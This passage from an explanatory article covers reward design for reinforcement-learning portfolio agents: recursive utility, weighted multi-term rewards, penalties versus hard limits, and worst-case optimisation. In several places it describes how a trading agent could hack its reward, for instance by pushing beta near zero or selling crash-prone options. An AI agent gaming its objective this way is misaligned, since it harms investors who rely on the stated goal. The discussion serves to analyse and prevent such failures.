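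The new parameter, ψ, measures how willing the investor is to move spending from one date to another. Ordinary power utility is the special case in which ψ = 1/ρ. If next period's value is equally likely to be 80 or 120, an investor with ρ = 5 values it the same as a guaranteed 91. If ψ were 1, the lowest steady spending that the investor in the spending example would accept would rise from 67 to 87 a year.

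In the coin-toss game, ψ affects how much an investor spends but not the share of remaining wealth they stake. An investor with ρ = 3 stakes 8.3% whatever ψ is. The distinction matters more when returns are predictable, because the investor may then want assets that do well when future opportunities get worse.

*Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on this objective with ρ = 5. The learning algorithm can't calculate M exactly, so it samples ten possible outcomes for the next period, estimates the value of each and combines them with the formula for M. The agents divided money among 110 South Korean exchange-traded funds. The table averages results over ten ways of splitting the data into training and test periods. All the trained agents in the table used PPO, and the random agent appears twice because the study ran it under two reward labels.

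| Agent | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return | 1.22 | 12.3% | −6.5% |
| Mean-variance | 1.43 | 13.7% | −3.7% |
| Recursive utility | 2.07 | 10.4% | +8.2% |
| Random trades, first run | 2.28 | 6.7% | −0.1% |
| Random trades, second run | 2.66 | 6.7% | +1.7% |

The recursive-utility agent beat the other two trained agents on all three measures, but random trading had a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown. An equal split among all the funds also had a higher Sharpe ratio. Random trades don't depend on the reward, so the difference of 0.38 between the two random runs gives an idea of the noise. With A2C, another training algorithm, the mean-variance agent had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than the recursive-utility agent (2.61 against 2.48). The printed figures are also hard to reconcile. A Sharpe ratio of 1.22 with the reported volatility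 of 23% implies an average gain of almost 29% a year, but the same agent lost 6.5%.

The experiment doesn't really test the separation of risk aversion from patience. The agent's "spending" appears in the formula but never reduces its wealth, so the agent doesn't have to choose between spending now and later. At most, the results show the effect of a more risk-averse objective.

### Weighted rewards

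Another approach is to list everything the investor cares about and give each item a weight. The reward proposed by Srivastava and colleagues has four terms:

- w₁ × annualised return
- − w₂ × downside deviation
- w₃ × (average return − benchmark's average return)/beta
- w₄ × (annualised return − safe rate)/beta

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to rise and fall by the same percentage as the market. The last term is the Treynor ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but includes only market risk.

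Equal weights don't give these terms equal influence, because the printed formulas use annual returns in two terms but measure downside deviation per day. For a portfolio with a beta of 1, a safe rate of zero and all four weights at 0.25, an extra percentage point of annual return adds about 0.005 to the reward. Doubling the daily downside deviation from 0.6% to 1.2% subtracts only 0.0015. The agent would therefore double its downside deviation to gain just over 0.3 percentage points of annual return. Srivastava and colleagues mention that a designer may need to rescale the terms.

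Dividing by beta also makes reward hacking possible. A portfolio that earns 2% a year with a beta of 0.05 has a Treynor ratio of 0.4, compared with 0.12 for one that earns 12% with a beta of 1. With equal weights, the Treynor term alone makes the first portfolio score higher. The paper's analysis assumes that beta stays well above zero, but its agent can hold both long and short positions, which could bring beta close to zero.

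Srivastava and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, training agents with many combinations and comparing their "risk–return performance on historical data". They don't define that performance precisely or report the weights they chose. The definition matters because the score used to choose the weights becomes the real objective.

In the coin-toss game, for example, suppose the reward is the average return minus κ/2 times the squared downside deviation, measured against a target return of zero. The designer tries κ = 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 5, and the resulting agents stake 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The designer then compares the agents after 100 tosses.

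| Score used in the search | Winning κ | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wealth | 0.625 | 100% |
| Median wealth | 2.5 | 25% |
| Chance of a profit | 5 | 12.5% |
| Sharpe ratio per toss | All tie | Undetermined |

Every agent in the search had a penalty for losses, but the one with the highest mean wealth is still the one that bets everything. A better score would be the investor's own utility, calculated on data the agents didn't train on.

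A designer can also let the investor choose from several strategies. *Objective Driven Portfolio Construction Using Reinforcement Learning* varies the weight on drawdown to produce strategies ranging from low drawdown and low return to high drawdown and high return. Choosing a strategy may be easier than choosing a weight, but the investor still has to trust that future drawdowns will resemble those in the backtest.

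Srivastava and colleagues support their reward mostly with charts of individual shares. On NVIDIA, for example, their agent's profit peaked at 42% with a largest drawdown of 8%, while rival algorithms reached 38% with drawdowns of up to 15%. They didn't train the same agent on a single measure for comparison, so these results don't show that combining four measures prevents reward hacking.

### Penalties and hard limits

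An investor who says "never lose more than a fifth of my money" is describing a limit, and a penalty in the reward may not enforce it. In the coin-toss game, suppose the agent earns its profit as a reward but pays a penalty of w for each unit of loss beyond 5% of wealth. Its average reward for a stake above 12.5% is

0.05f − ½w × (0.4f − 0.05)

If w is below 0.25, the reward rises with the stake and the agent bets everything, whereas above 0.25 it stakes exactly 12.5%. A small error in the penalty can therefore remove the limit entirely. A squared penalty changes the stake more gradually, but the agent will still exceed the limit when the expected profit is high enough.

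A hard limit works outside the reward. For example, the trading software can reject any order that would break the limit. The simplest hard limits cap leverage or position size. Such a cap requires no forecast, so it still works when the agent's estimates are wrong.

Other limits apply to estimated losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Consider again the strategy that earns 1% in most months but has a 1-in-100 chance of losing 60%. A fifth of its worst 5% of months are crashes and the rest are gains of 1%, so its CVaR is

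0.2 × 60% − 0.8 × 1% = 11.2%

In the coin-toss game, the worst 5% of tosses are all tails, so CVaR is 0.4f. Limiting it to 5% of wealth caps the stake at 12.5%, which is the best stake for an investor with ρ = 2. An investor with ρ = 3 would want a smaller stake, so the agent needs a reward that matches the investor's ρ as well as the limit.

Alsabah and colleagues include a measure closely related to CVaR among those a robo-adviser could use. They note that it requires the full distribution of returns, whereas a mean-variance score requires only the average and variance. That makes CVaR hard to estimate from a short record. For the crash strategy, a five-year record without a crash would give a CVaR of −1%, meaning an average gain of 1% even in the worst months. The designer could instead limit the loss from a simulated 60% fall. Keeping that loss to at most 10% of wealth means putting no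 more than a sixth of wealth in the strategy.

A drawdown limit protects the investor's money but slows recovery after losses. Suppose an agent's wealth must never fall more than 20% below its peak, and the agent bets on a coin that gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. It starts with 100, stakes 25% of its wealth each time and gets tails twice, which leaves it with 81. It can now lose only 1 more before reaching the limit, so it can stake at most 2.5, and heads would add only 1.25. In a real market, prices can also fall so fast that the agent breaches the limit before it can sell.

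Limits also don't fix a bad objective. Singha (2026) notes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. An agent rewarded with the Sharpe ratio could keep its leverage within the limit and still sell options that lose heavily in a crash.

### When the objective remains uncertain

After measuring an investor's preferences, a designer may still have several plausible objectives. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent for the worst case. They start with a proxy and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. They then consider every reward that has a given correlation c with the proxy on the situations the reference policy visits, and maximise the agent's result under the least favourable one.

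Let G be the agent's improvement over the reference policy on the proxy, in standard deviations, and D a measure of how far its behaviour departs from that policy (the chi-squared divergence). The guaranteed improvement on the true reward is at least

c × G − √(1 − c²) × √(D − G²)

The first term is partial credit for improving the proxy. The second is a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour moves further from the reference policy. With G = 0.5 and D = 1, the result is +0.07 if c is 0.9 but −0.27 if c is 0.7, so the same change in behaviour is safe with a good proxy and could be harmful with a weaker one.

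Liu and colleagues also have a version for weighted rewards, for cases where the designer knows which terms matter but not their weights. The agent trains against the worst set of weights consistent with the proxy. This could replace the grid search in a reward like the one Srivastava and colleagues use, provided the list of terms is complete. This version lost some of its advantage when the proxy omitted terms from the true reward.

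The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a simulated tomato garden and language-model training, but no financial task. The new methods did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose c, so they tried several values. A trading firm would have the same problem, and its choice of c would determine how cautious the agent became.

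In trading, the reference policy could be the investor's existing portfolio. If that portfolio has never included sold options, the correlation does not limit how bad selling them might be, so in theory the agent should avoid selling them. In practice, a neural network estimates how far the agent has departed from the reference policy, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may miss rare events.

Singha's method instead reduces the reward wherever it seems unreliable, either because several value estimates disagree or because human ratings vary. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated grid worlds and also did well in robot-control tasks. The human ratings came from simulated annotators, and this method hasn't been tested in finance either.

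A designer can apply the worst-case idea to the coin-toss game without either algorithm. Suppose a client's ρ could be 1, 2 or 3. An investor with ρ = 3 values any bet least, so planning for the worst case means staking 8.3%. If the client actually has log utility (ρ = 1), they lose the equivalent of nearly 0.3% of wealth per toss compared with their best stake. Staking 12.5% limits the loss to about 0.15%, whichever value of ρ is correct.
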